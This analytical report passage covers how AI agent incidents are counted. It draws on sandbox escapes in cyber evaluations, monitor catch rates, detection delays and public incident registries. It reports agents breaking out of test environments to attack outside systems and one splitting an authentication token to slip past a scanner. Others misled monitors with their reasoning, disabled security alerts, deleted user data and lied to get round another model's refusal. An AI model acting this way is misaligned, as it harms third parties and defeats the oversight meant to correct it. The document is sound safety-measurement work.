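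Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search is a rate of about one in 23,500, and seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither rate is the probability that an agent attacks an outsider when it can reach the internet and cannot finish its task, because most of these runs presumably did not meet both conditions. The four Opus 4.7 runs were also repeats of one exercise, so they are poor evidence of how many exercises would go wrong.

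Anthropic changed its mind about the cause within six weeks. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that the internet was unavailable and said they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output from the original run in isolation, labelled 79 percent of the outputs as probably real. During that run, the model had clearly labelled about 1 percent that way.

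In the September experiments, stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say it was real but no less likely to continue. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the malicious package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anyone who classified these incidents by cause in August would have attributed them to human error, and would have had to reclassify at least some of them a month later.

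### AISI, Google and Meta

AISI's own incident also happened in July. Agents in its cyber tests took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Bouke quotes AISI's explanation that an error in the prompt had led the agent to believe wrongly that its task had no solution. The environment had an open path to the internet and credentials that the agents could use, and several agents communicated through an improvised channel, as at OpenAI. The barrier that held was a software maintainer, who refused the malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted it, the code could have reached everyone who used the software. One refusal is weak evidence that another maintainer would also refuse, particularly if the next agent disguised the code better. AISI reported the events itself in August.

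AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent. That is about 1,900 times the rate at which Anthropic found models entering a company's systems in its 141,006 runs. Much of the gap may come from what each organisation counted. Unsanctioned actions are a broader category, and AISI's count came from a small set of runs, while Anthropic's covered every cyber test in which it thought the model could have reached the internet.

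Google's Gemini reached real systems in May and Meta's Muse Spark did so in July, both during tests run by Irregular. Both cases became public in August. Bouke's summary lists an open internet path and a test target that matched a real system as causes in both cases. Gemini also had access to exposed credentials, and Meta's case involved a reported misconfiguration.

Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real, but it had already broken in, so stopping limited the incidents without preventing them. Three cases are also too few to show that it stops reliably. If the cases were independent, a model that failed to stop 63 percent of the time would still stop in all three about 5 percent of the time. For Muse Spark, Bouke found no statement of whether the model stopped. The summary describes both cases as having an effect outside the permitted scope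 but gives no detail of the damage.

Six incidents, four at Anthropic and one each at Google and Meta, therefore came from exercises that Irregular built or ran. Because they share a supplier, they are not six independent measurements of how often test environments fail, and nuclear analysts would look for a common cause. A shared supplier also creates a risk, because one mistake there can affect the newest models of competing companies at about the same time.

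### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke's audit collected 22 incidents dated between 1 January 2025 and 26 September 2026. Each was a publicly documented event in which an agent built on a language model, acting through tools, caused or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator had approved. Each also needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a government body, rather than press coverage alone. Twelve incidents took place during evaluations and six during internal tests. In another three, agents in training or under evaluation reached public services, and the last involved an agent in ordinary use. In two of the internal tests, the effect stayed inside the sandbox by design.

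In 13 of the 22 cases, the source reports that the agent continued instead of stopping or asking a person. In five, the source doesn't report whether the agent continued. The other four are Gemini's stops, the research model's late stop, Opus 4.6's failed abort, and a case in which a Claude model contacted regulators and the media without its operator's approval.

Only one source for the 13 cases, the Opus 4.6 report, establishes whether the agent had a way to stop. In that case the command for giving up was broken, and the model tried to give up seven more times. An agent can always do nothing, but a test may count that as failure. Giving an agent a way out makes a large difference. In ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, but only 9 percent of the time when it could flag the task for a person. In Anthropic's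 replays, when the research model had a command for abandoning the task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target.

Bouke's mathematical model explains why stopping matters so much. On each attempt at an impossible task, an agent escapes with probability e or stops safely with probability g. Otherwise it tries again, up to K attempts. If these probabilities stay constant:

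probability of escape = e/(e + g) × [1 − (1 − e − g)^K]

Suppose that e, the agent's chance of escaping on each attempt, is one in 1,000, and that it gets 1,000 attempts. If it never gives up, it has a 63 percent chance of escaping. If it has a 0.9 percent chance of giving up on each attempt, its chance of escaping falls to 10 percent, even though e is unchanged. A test that allows agents more time therefore needs a better way for them to give up.

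Bouke also splits the chance of escape on each attempt into two factors:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent tries something out of bounds, and b is the probability that the environment lets it succeed. A better sandbox lowers b, and better training mostly lowers a. The environment can also affect a, since an agent may try more often where trying seems to work.

Incident reports do not contain enough information to estimate either. They rarely give the number of attempts that the sandbox blocked before one got through. Nine of the 22 leave unclear whether the agent could have done its task within the rules, and most of those from evaluations do not say when the event was detected. In one case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, OpenAI detected it on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

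An open internet path was present in 19 of the audit's 22 incidents, and the environment let the agent through in 20. These figures do not mean that sandboxes usually fail, because people mostly write incident reports after something has got through. Tests in which the sandbox contained the agent are missing from the audit, just as Corcoran's method of starting from disasters leaves out similar events that ended well.

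The coding is also somewhat subjective. A second coder, working independently, agreed with the first in 86 percent of incidents on whether several agents had coordinated, in 77 percent on whether the agent had stopped, and in only 55 percent on whether the task was possible. Agreement on the last question was low mostly because one coder inferred an answer where the other wrote "unknown". Bouke later tightened the rule on stopping, so that silence no longer counts as evidence that an agent continued. The list is also incomplete, since it contains only incidents that developers and evaluators chose to publish and that one researcher's search found.

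### Misconfigured tests and finished products

The companies' main defence is that these tests are weak evidence about the products people use. The agents' task was to hack something, the usual safeguards were off, and somebody had set up the environment badly. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents, the deletion of a company's live database in July 2025, happened in deployment.

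In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that giving its models its products' software and instructions could cut their tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents, while the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two.

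These results are good evidence that figures such as the 8 percent at AISI are not the rates at which ordinary users' agents attack people. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop the next incident, because each company tested them on an event it had already studied. Even so, one of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 case. The results also come from the companies that sell the products.

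A misconfiguration is still a barrier failure. The switch at Buncefield did not work because nobody had fitted a padlock, and no investigator dismissed the explosion as the result of poor set-up. Nuclear plants report maintenance errors and design faults along with broken pumps. People will keep making such mistakes, so a safety estimate has to include them. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but all three conditions were common where the attack happened. Unsolved tasks made up more than a fifth of the benchmark, OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

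The misconfiguration also made the tests more like deployment in one respect. Agents working for customers are often given internet access, live credentials and permission to change real files because their work requires them. For these agents, b in Bouke's formula may be close to one by design, so safety depends mainly on the agents rarely trying anything out of bounds and on whatever reviews their actions. The accidental internet connections gave evaluators some evidence about a, how often agents try such things, though in exercises that strongly encouraged attacks.

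How much to discount these incidents for missing safeguards depends on the risk being estimated. An analyst estimating how often a released product will attack someone would need to discount them heavily, and nobody has a reliable figure for the discount. Estimates of the danger inside AI companies need no such discount, because the newest models run there first, often with safeguards off. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would never have appeared in statistics about products. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called that attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

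## Misbehaviour found inside AI companies

AI companies use their newest models internally before release and log what the agents do. Because staff give the agents real work, misbehaviour in those logs often occurs in conditions closer to ordinary use than those of a hacking exercise. But outsiders learn of it only if the company notices and publishes it. The number of known cases therefore depends on how hard companies look as well as on how often agents misbehave.

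### Live monitors

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

In one internal OpenAI evaluation, the model found a better way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, then submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but competitors had already seen the method. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

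In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner stopped it after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

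Checking actions one at a time misses this kind of workaround because each step can look acceptable. OpenAI's replacement monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The company also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs and built new tests from the incidents.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot calculate a catch rate, and the replays did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour.

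One of the misses was an agent's command to kill every process it had permission to kill in its computing environment. The command timed out before it ran, so only luck prevented the damage and made this a near miss. The "low-severity" rating may still be fair, since the damage would have been confined to that environment, but OpenAI does not say whether it rated events by what happened or by what could have happened.

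Live monitors could yield a rate of misbehaviour, because the company knows how many sessions they covered, but they miss anything outside those sessions. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in internal use of one model since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its staff linked the attack on Hugging Face to the company's own agents. The attack came out of cyber tests, so the two statements can both be true.

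### Logs, reasoning and staff

Reviewers can also read logs afterwards, along with the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, and look through entire runs for things that no live monitor was checking. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. Anyone who judged safety by the number of alerts would have seen no sign of a problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's.

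Log reviews yield a useful failure rate when reviewers count the opportunities to misbehave as well as the failures. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) did this at OpenAI, looking at how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six succeeded less often in the tests.

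This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better whenever they recognised a test. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. A test could therefore overstate how often agents ignore warnings at work. OpenAI says that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, so the tests still helped in comparing models. The study covers fairly common decisions, so it is weak evidence about rare and severe ones.

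Staff sometimes notice signs of misbehaviour that automated systems were not built to detect. For example, an OpenAI team spotted agents' notes weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Staff reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because nobody records how much activity staff looked at without noticing anything.

In some cases, nobody may have been checking for misbehaviour. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic to ask whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic from its test environments before 23 July and, if the company had kept network logs, who was responsible for reviewing them. The office was repeating a question that Anthropic had not addressed in its earlier reply.

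Records kept by the outside system are a useful check on all of these routes because the agent does not write them. TechRadar points out that an AI company can see what its agent sent, but only the owner of the receiving system can see what the agent did there.

### Searches prompted by another company

Anthropic started searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. To save time, it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and as a result missed the January incident with Opus 4.6. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR.

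According to Anthropic, the wider search that followed covered 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and this one had the advantage that its designers already knew what the four looked like.

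Anthropic then looked for less serious events, including some in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. It published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes models exploiting software flaws, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and working around restrictions on data and on the company's own tools. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

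*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while filling in example content on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

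Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives other examples. Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run its calculations there. While an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for work, the model reached paid public data with an access token that a state agency's website gives to every visitor.

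The model that submitted the false tip had been told not to log in or share personal information, but its instructions did not bar it from submitting forms. The police spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators. This was a near miss in which the barrier belonged to the police, who did not know that a test was under way.

A company can report how many transcripts a search like this covered, but most of them probably gave the agent no chance to misbehave. The search also finds only what its designers thought to look for. If Anthropic had stopped after its first search, the public would know of only three incidents at the company. A lack of published incidents at a company could mean that its agents behave well or that it hasn't searched.

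Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar events by removing most of the opportunities for them, so a lower count next year would be poor evidence that the models had improved.

### How long discovery takes

Where the dates of these events have been published, they show how long a case can go unnoticed. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

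| Case | Event | Company detected it | Public learned of it | Event to detection | Detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 break-in | January | August | 9 September | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three July cases | April | 23–30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | A week or less |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | 54 days | 44 days |
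| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Ended 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 7 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days | 11 days |
| Anthropic, first visa form | August 2025 or May 2026 | Late September | 9 October | About 13 or 4 months | 1 to 3 weeks |

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal. The sources disagree about the dates of the visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while Hoefer puts them in May and August, apparently of the same year. The detection date comes from a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, which Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

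OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack fastest, after the victim noticed the intrusion and announced it. When the company had to find an event itself, it took at least 54 days.

Late notification can also lead to the loss of evidence. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the event and that organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. An agency following that practice would have had six days left to save its logs. Philadelphia's police department called the delay in notifying it "unacceptable".

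Delay also means that any recent count is too low. Suppose events happen at a steady rate and the time to detection is random, with an average of D days and an exponential distribution (each undetected event is equally likely to come to light on any given day). Of the events in the last T days, the share already detected is:

share detected = 1 − (D/T) × (1 − e^(−T/D))

With an average detection delay of 60 days, a company that counted its incidents on the last day of a 90-day quarter would have detected only 48 percent of them, compared with 83 percent for a 360-day year. An analyst who compared the latest quarter with earlier ones without allowing for this delay could wrongly conclude that misbehaviour had fallen.

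The average delay is probably longer than the published cases suggest, because the events with the longest delays have not yet been discovered. Much of what companies published between July and October came from searches that began in July, so the number of disclosures in those months is only weak evidence that agents were misbehaving more often than in the spring.

### What monitors miss

Some misbehaviour will never come to light. If a monitor catches a known share of bad actions, an analyst can correct for the rest:

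actual number = recorded number ÷ share caught

If a monitor catches 80 percent of bad actions and has recorded 40, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50, including ten it missed. Even if the 80 percent figure is exact, chance alone makes any total from about 43 to 58 plausible.

The calculation assumes that every bad action has the same 80 percent chance of detection. Suppose the company measured that rate on 70 past cases, of which the monitor caught 56. It caught 54 of 60 plain cases, but only 2 of 10 in which the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate. If half of the bad actions in real use are of the second kind, the monitor catches only 55 percent of all bad actions, and 40 recorded actions imply that about 73 actually occurred.

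About 33 of the 40 recorded actions would be plain, so the company would think its agents rarely disguised anything, even though 29 of the 33 actions it missed would be disguised.

There is evidence that real monitors fail in this way. Anthropic's monitors caught the company's other incidents but missed the one that concerned Anthropic most, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled them. OpenAI's long-horizon model likewise got its token past a scanner by learning what the scanner looked for.

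The share of misbehaviour that monitors catch can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of one model's bad actions and 60 percent of its successor's, and records 40 for each. The actual numbers would be 50 and about 67, so misbehaviour would have risen by a third with no change in the recorded count.

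Bouke distinguishes monitors that stop a run from those that only observe it. An agent that hides its actions from the first kind is more likely to escape. Hiding them from the second kind does not change the run but leaves the record incomplete, so estimates of how often agents try to escape, and how often they succeed, are too low.

A company can measure the share of misbehaviour its monitors catch by testing them on known cases. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions an October publication in which OpenAI described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Results for each kind of incident would be much more useful than one overall figure. But staff can only include the kinds they think of. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise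 that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

Reading a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed would avoid that limit, but bad actions are so rare that a small sample would probably contain none. If a monitor had missed ten bad runs in a million, reading 10,000 of the million would give about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one. If the reader found none, the rule of three would put the 95 percent upper bound at about 300 bad runs in the million.

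### Blocked actions

An agent's blocked attempt to do something forbidden is the closest match in AI to a classic near miss. Researchers need to count blocked attempts to separate Bouke's two factors, which are how often an agent tries something forbidden and how often the environment allows it.

Suppose two companies each report that five agents escaped in 100,000 runs. The first company's sandbox also blocked 95 attempts, so the agents tried 100 times and the sandbox failed once in 20. The second company's sandbox blocked 49,995, so the agents tried 50,000 times and the sandbox failed once in 10,000. The first company has a poor sandbox, while the second has a good one but agents that often try to escape. If both sandboxes stopped working, the first company might expect about 100 escapes in the same number of runs and the second about 50,000. These figures are rough, since an agent may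 try more or less often after its first success.

Bouke examined 102 published safety evaluations of agents, of which 87 recorded when an agent crossed a boundary or broke its specification. Few separated blocked attempts from successful ones, and none reported everything needed to estimate the chances of escape and of safe stopping.

Companies have several reasons not to publish counts of blocked actions. One is that most blocks may be false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves real misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 80 percent of it but wrongly flags one innocent run in 1,000. A million runs would then produce 80 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 93 percent of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI made the first version of its new monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt users less often. Its count of pauses should therefore fall even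 if the model behaves as before.

If a monitor blocks an agent at its first suspicious step, nobody learns whether the agent would have gone on to do damage or stopped by itself. OpenAI says blocking limits what it can learn about how its models would act without safeguards.

Companies also have a legal incentive not to publish. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor what a company knew and when. A company that publicly reported 50,000 blocked escapes would also look worse than a rival that never checked for them and so blocked none.

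False alarms, at least, are easy to correct for. A company can have people check a random sample of flags and publish the result along with the total number of runs. If 7 of 100 sampled flags were real, the 1,080 flags in the example would contain about 76 real cases, and probably between 30 and 150.

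## Public databases and user reports

Outsiders cannot read AI companies' logs, so they rely on user posts, news stories and security researchers' disclosures. Several groups now collect these accounts. Their totals range from 44 incidents to more than 1,600, mostly because the groups use different criteria for including incidents.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. Its staff search X for posts in which people share evidence of an AI system acting against their wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype, which covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

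They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that the user or developer does not share. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, because it could be a precursor of scheming. They found incidents in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
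2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly unrelated posts, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of these from 0 to 9 for how credibly it documented scheming or something related. A post needed a 5, which meant clear evidence of behaviour that scheming explained better than an ordinary error did. Of the 183,420 posts, 895 passed.
4. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

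No case scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code that an agent had offered, and the agent then published a blog post shaming him. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify, so a threshold of 6 would have cut the total to 182. The scoring model did about as well as a person. On 52 test posts, its agreement with the consensus of two experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Still, a model that gave slightly higher scores could raise the total a lot.

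The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory later counted 306 in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and a report of 28 August gave a total of 1,664 for the year so far. Newspapers reported that the monthly count had nearly doubled, and The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) called July a record.

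The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July, or 9.9 a day, which may be a record for a calendar month. It counted 319 between 9 February and 12 March, or 10.0 a day. If it counted the same way both times, most of the doubling in July was a return to the earlier rate after a quiet June.

Most of the 2026 cases came from software developers who used AI at work, and most caused no significant harm, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). One agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to make room for its own user. The Observatory says that a growing proportion of its cases are severe, judged by the degree of deception or misalignment.

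### The Agent Incident Registry

The Observatory's researchers look for one kind of behaviour on one website. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, press reports and academic demonstrations, for any public failure of an AI agent. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records for 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

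The registry labels what the AI system did separately from whether anyone was harmed. The agent acted in 380 records. In the others, it was mostly the target of an attack, or a person acted on what it had written. Kumar and colleagues focus on the 336 records in which a generative system acted, which excludes self-driving cars, for example. A harm counts as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence, so a researcher's proof that an email could make an assistant leak data counts as a demonstrated harm, not a realised one.

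The records also carry a label for how the event became public:

| How it became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed to the vendor or by it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 336 main records, 81 (24 percent) involved realised harm. This share depends heavily on who publishes. One independent research website supplied 75 of the records, none with realised harm, and without them the share would be 31 percent.

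Comparing harm across levels of autonomy can mislead because the records come from different mixes of sources. Realised harm appears in 8 percent of the main records about assistants and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous systems, but researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 42 percent for assistants and 45 percent for fully autonomous systems.

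Only 5 of the registry's 92 failures with no attacker were harmless. An industry with working safeguards should have far more near misses than accidents, so the registry, like Bouke's audit, probably omits nearly all near misses. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish whether a control worked, so an analyst could not use the registry to estimate the branch probabilities in an event tree.

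The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in what the registry contains. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so nobody knows how often two independent coders would agree.

### Press reports, company documents and traces

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw heavily on news stories, so they usually include events that interested a journalist, which favours reports of harm to identifiable people. For example, Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reading system to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. This was an abuse of an AI system, but it has little to do with whether an agent could escape its developer's control.

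The OECD monitor groups news articles, labels them as incidents or hazards, and uses AI to write the summaries. On 29 August it logged press coverage of the Observatory's July figures as a separate event, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026). That one entry covers more than 300 incidents, and any that had already been reported in the news could be in the monitor twice.

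METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has only 44 cases, all of an agent knowingly acting against its user's intention. METR grades them by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, which is a closer measure of how bad an event could have been than a record of harm. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

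Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests, two from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents. Of the public cases, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post, perhaps only because Anthropic published more. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

Agents also leave traces on other people's websites, which outsiders can find without anyone's cooperation. In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then kept finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Outsiders can find these traces only when agents write somewhere public and the page survives.

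### What the counts are good for

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour can occur. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a coding agent that got round a safety refusal by another company's model by claiming the request was for people with hearing impairments. They also found Gemini wrongly concluding during ordinary use that it was being tested. Before these reports, the evidence for such behaviour came mainly from experiments, where critics could attribute the behaviour to the set-up.

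Between late December 2025 and early March 2026, six users separately reported that Claude had deleted data it should have kept, including a database, some user accounts and a downloads folder. Six reports are not enough to estimate how often this happens, but they are good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one user's computer. A developer could respond by making the agent ask before it deletes anything.

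The collections can also expose gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, so a perfect score would be no evidence about the 92 failures in the registry that happened without one.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = agent-hours × incidents per agent-hour × share of incidents that someone posts

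Suppose that over six months people use agents twice as much, the agents become 20 percent less likely to misbehave in any given hour, and users become somewhat more willing to post about misbehavior. The public would see only the combined effect of these changes on the number of reports.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 100 million | 200 million |
| Incidents per 100,000 agent-hours | 2.0 | 1.6 |
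| Actual incidents | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Share posted | 10% | 12.5% |
| Reports | 200 | 400 |

Reports double from 200 to 400 even though the agents have improved. The same counts would appear if use and posting habits stayed the same and the agents caused incidents twice as often. The total number of incidents also matters, because 3,200 incidents give more chances for a disaster than 2,000, even if each hour of use is safer.

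Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in public attention. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that passed their first screening rose only 1.7-fold and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. A general increase in complaints is therefore unlikely to explain most of the growth. But neither comparison measures how much people used agents. Incidents rose about 2.9-fold relative to screened posts, and a tripling of the hours people spent running agents would account for all of that. Such a tripling is plausible because several products for running agents came out during those months, including the open-source framework OpenClaw in November 2025. The researchers accept that more use, changed reporting habits or worse behaviour could each be responsible.

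Attention may have mattered more in July 2026, when news of the attack on Hugging Face gave users a new reason to post about misbehaving agents. The Observatory could check this from its daily counts. If the rise began before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the news cannot have started it.

Figures for exposure are scarce and crude. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Meta's Muse agents quickly passed four million users after their release in September. Neither number measures how many hours the agents ran or reflects what permissions they had. For open-weight models, even the developer cannot see the incidents, because other people run the model on their own machines.

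Companies that host their own models do know how much those models are used. A LessWrong post, *we should start looking for scheming in the wild*, proposes using that figure to estimate a base rate of scheming in real use. The share of cases that anyone notices could still change, as it can with company monitors. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities.

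### How far the sources overlap

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected, but they give no number. Part of the gap exists because the two collections have different purposes, since incidents such as a deleted folder rarely make the news.

Two collections that include the same event can date or count it differently. Kumar and colleagues record that in July 2025 Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The Observatory's researchers counted five Replit incidents in their study period, October 2025 to January 2026. By their descriptions, two of the five posts were about a database deleted during a code freeze, apparently the same one. Two more were about a later event, in which the agent wiped a codebase, and one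 was a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. The five incidents were probably two events, one of which happened before the period began.

A few errors like this hardly affect a total of 698, but they matter more for an analyst who picks out the worst cases, because people keep posting about those for months. The automatic merging did correctly combine 112 posts about the most viral case, one user's deleted emails, into a single incident.

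Measuring the overlap between collections properly could help to estimate how many incidents are missing from all of them. Suppose one list has 300 incidents, another has 100, and 10 are on both. The first list contains a tenth of the incidents on the second, so if the two are independent, it probably contains about a tenth of all incidents, and the true total is near 3,000. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. For AI incidents, the estimate could be too low because widely publicized cases tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither. It could be too high if the lists have different inclusion rules, because few cases can then appear on both. An analyst would have to begin with incidents that meet both lists' rules, such as failures in real use with no attacker.

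## Rules for reporting near misses

Public collections of AI incidents omit nearly all near misses, partly because the companies that see them rarely have to report them. Older industries have had the same problem and have tried both mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares how nine US industries collect reports: nuclear power, aviation, rail, dams, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, healthcare, cybersecurity and workplace safety.

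### Lessons from other industries

Pilots and other aviation staff can send accounts of mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975. Its staff remove names and other identifying details. With certain exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA had the space agency NASA run the system, because NASA has no power over airlines and people would trust it more. By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, some with information that no other source had.

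A railway version of this scheme, also run by NASA, has mostly failed. Only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute part of the aviation scheme's success to the FAA involving the industry early in its design. Protection from punishment is evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

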